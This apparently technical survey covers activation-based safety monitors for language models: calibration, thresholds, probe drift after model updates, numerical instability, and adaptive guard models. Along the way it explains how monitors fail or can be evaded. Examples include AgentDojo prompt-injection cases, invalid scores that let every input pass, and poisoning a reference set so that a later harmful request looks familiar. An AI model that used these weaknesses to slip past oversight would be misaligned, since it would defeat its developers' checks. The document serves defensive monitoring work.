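The calibration examples must be independent, and each should cover the unit of work that an alarm affects. If one alarm stops a whole task and the monitor scores the task ten times, a 5% false alarm rate per score can become 40% per task (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the scores are independent). Calibrating on the highest score in each complete task avoids this. A thousand scores from 20 tasks then count as 20 examples.

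### A high AUROC with no detections

Gao's main test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent reads tool output containing a hidden malicious instruction. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Gao ran each case up to ten times and counted it as positive if the agent obeyed at least once.

A probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual runs. It caught none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, and four at the threshold for 10%.

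A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful inputs at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless inputs, while a strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless ones. For example, a monitor that ranks every harmful input above 95% of harmless inputs but below the other 5% has an AUROC of 0.95, yet its recall is zero at any FPR below 5%.

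Thresholds can also fail to carry over to new data. Two other monitors in the same test, one of them based only on activations, were meant to have a false alarm rate of at most 10%, but their rates on the test cases were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculated that a rate as high as 18.7% would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so they almost certainly didn't.

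The test was small, with a single 7-billion-parameter model and slightly fewer positive cases than Gao had planned. Activations helped more on conversations from McKenzie and colleagues' dataset, where adding them to a monitor based on words alone raised the share of high-stakes cases caught at the 5% setting from 38% to 64%.

### Testing a stream of traffic

A single flag is weak evidence that anything has changed, but an unusual number of flags is much stronger evidence. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to services with a limited purpose, such as a shop's assistant that should not give medical advice. It trains a linear classifier to separate familiar requests from a sample of unfamiliar ones, picks the layer where the classifier works best, and sets the threshold by conformal calibration. It then tests whether the classifier is rejecting more requests than expected.

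The test keeps a running product E, which starts at 1. Suppose the classifier should reject at most 5% of familiar requests, and the developer wants to notice if the rate rises to 20%. Each rejection multiplies E by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each accepted request multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. At a rejection rate of 5%, E stays the same on average. At 20%, it tends to grow and would pass 100 after roughly 33 requests.

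If the true rate is no higher than 5%, the chance that E ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the developer checks it. An ordinary statistical test doesn't allow such repeated checking. (The bound requires this particular threshold to reject no more than 5%, which conformal calibration guarantees only on average.)

A developer can tell from a rise in E that the reference set is out of date, for example after the service launches in a new country. E won't reveal one harmful conversation in 10,000, because a few extra rejections are too few to notice among thousands of ordinary ones.

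The table compares the SCOPE classifier with the Mahalanobis distance on Llama 2 7B. The last column gives the share of familiar requests that each method rejects when set to reject 95% of unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar requests | Method | AUROC | Familiar requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Mahalanobis distance | 0.999 | 0.5% |
| | SCOPE | 1.000 | 0% |
| Travel | Mahalanobis distance | 0.861 | 74.5% |
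| | SCOPE | 1.000 | 0% |
| Some kinds of banking request | Mahalanobis distance | 0.671 | 82.6% |
| | SCOPE | 0.958 | 18.2% |

The large gains came on near-OOD requests, where training on unfamiliar examples gave SCOPE an important advantage over the Mahalanobis distance, which used only familiar data. In the travel and banking tests, SCOPE's unfamiliar training examples seem to have been of the same kind as the ones it had to detect. The comparison supports training on unfamiliar examples if a developer knows what to expect, but it doesn't show that SCOPE would recognise something unforeseen.

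### What happens when the monitored model changes?

A monitor reads the activations of one model, but developers update their models often. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open-weight models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new activations. Some updates quantised the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, and others fine-tuned it with LoRA adapters.

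| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1–3% of tests | None |
| LoRA adapter | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the model | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA adapter on a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

Probes for private information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for requests the model should refuse. AUROC again understated the practical damage. For harmful requests, its median drop was only 0.024, but recall at a 1% FPR fell by ten percentage points.

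New probes trained on the updated activations recovered about 98% of the lost performance in the median case, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the relevant direction rather than erased it. This suggests a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Duan reports that this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, by a lenient standard: a probe had to recover half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. For privacy and harmfulness, the average recovery was nearly complete.

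Duan tested probes rather than unfamiliarity scores, but a Mahalanobis distance would have the same problem because its mean and covariance describe the old model's activations. If fine-tuning shifted every activation, the distance would probably flag a large share of ordinary traffic. These false alarms would be disruptive, but the developer would notice them, whereas a probe that misses more attacks gives no warning.

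Developers can also look for changes in the activations directly. *The Geometric Canary*, by Raju (2026), measures how an update changes the distances between pairs of inputs. This requires a fixed set of prompts but no labels. When Raju made small changes to models that barely affected their accuracy, the method raised a false alarm in 6.5% of cases, compared with 38.7% for Procrustes distance, an older measure. When Raju gradually added noise to 26 text-embedding models, the method gave the earliest warning in 73% of them.

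This measure can miss changes that break a monitoring probe. If an update rotated all the activations together, the distances between them would stay the same, but a fixed probe would be reading the wrong direction. To know whether a probe still works, a developer has to test it on labelled examples after each update and measure its recall at the threshold it actually uses.

### Small numerical differences

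Activations can change slightly even if the model doesn't. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the number format and on how many requests the hardware processes together (the batch size). Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes on three models while varying the number format and batch size. This changed 0.076% of the probes' classifications on prompts and 2.8% during text generation.

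The increase came almost entirely from changes in the text. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks, and everything after that token may differ. Where two runs produced different text, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with about 0.1% where the text was the same. An investigator who reruns a flagged conversation may therefore get a different answer and no alarm, so the pipeline should save the original text and scores.

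Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam. The changes were about equally common in both directions, so overall accuracy barely changed. Nearest-neighbour scores may be less stable. In one common 16-bit format, changing the batch size sometimes replaced one of an input's ten nearest neighbours, even at the prompt.

One combination, Gemma-3-4B in a different 16-bit format, failed completely because its activations exceeded the largest number the format can represent and became invalid values. In most programming languages, a comparison with such a value returns "false", so a monitor that only checks whether the score is above the threshold would let every input through. The monitor therefore needs a separate check for invalid scores.

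### Learning from flagged inputs

Logged conversations can improve the monitor, but only if someone labels them correctly. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this process with a small guard model, based on GPT-2, that blocks prompts it classifies as unsafe. It also computes the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt to the nearer of two groups, safe and unsafe. A prompt whose distance passes a threshold triggers a small update to the guard model through a LoRA adapter.

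In tests with new types of jailbreak, the distance detected 95.5% of the attacks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. The guard model reached its best defence rate after a median of two updates, although one attack took 38. It also kept most of its performance on familiar prompts, where its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 85%.

The share of flagged prompts that are attacks depends on how common attacks are. In traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, most flagged prompts would probably be harmless. The system would learn to block new languages and topics if it treated every flagged prompt as an attack, and to accept real attacks if it treated every one as harmless.

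Accepting attacks into the reference set is the more dangerous error because a few examples could make similar attacks look familiar. Twenty examples were enough to make Swahili look mostly familiar, and 20 mislabelled attacks could do the same for a new kind of attack. An adversary could also exploit this without any labelling mistakes, by sending many harmless requests in an unusual format, waiting for reviewers to add them to the reference set, and then using the format for a harmful request.

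The labelling process can reduce the risk. Alfano and colleagues had a language model answer a series of questions about each passage, and explored more than one answer when the model was uncertain. They used the label only if every set of answers led to the same verdict, and left the other passages out of the training penalty. A developer could apply the same rule to flagged conversations and send those with conflicting verdicts to a person.

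Updating the harm probe along with the reference set also helps. Adding harmless examples to the reference set removes the "unfamiliar" flag from everything that resembles them, so the decision then depends on a probe that may never have been trained on a harmful example in that style. When McKenzie and colleagues adapted their probes to a new setting, half of the examples they added were high-stakes. A developer can similarly write harmful requests in the new style, train the probe on some of them, and check that the updated monitor flags the rest before deploying it.
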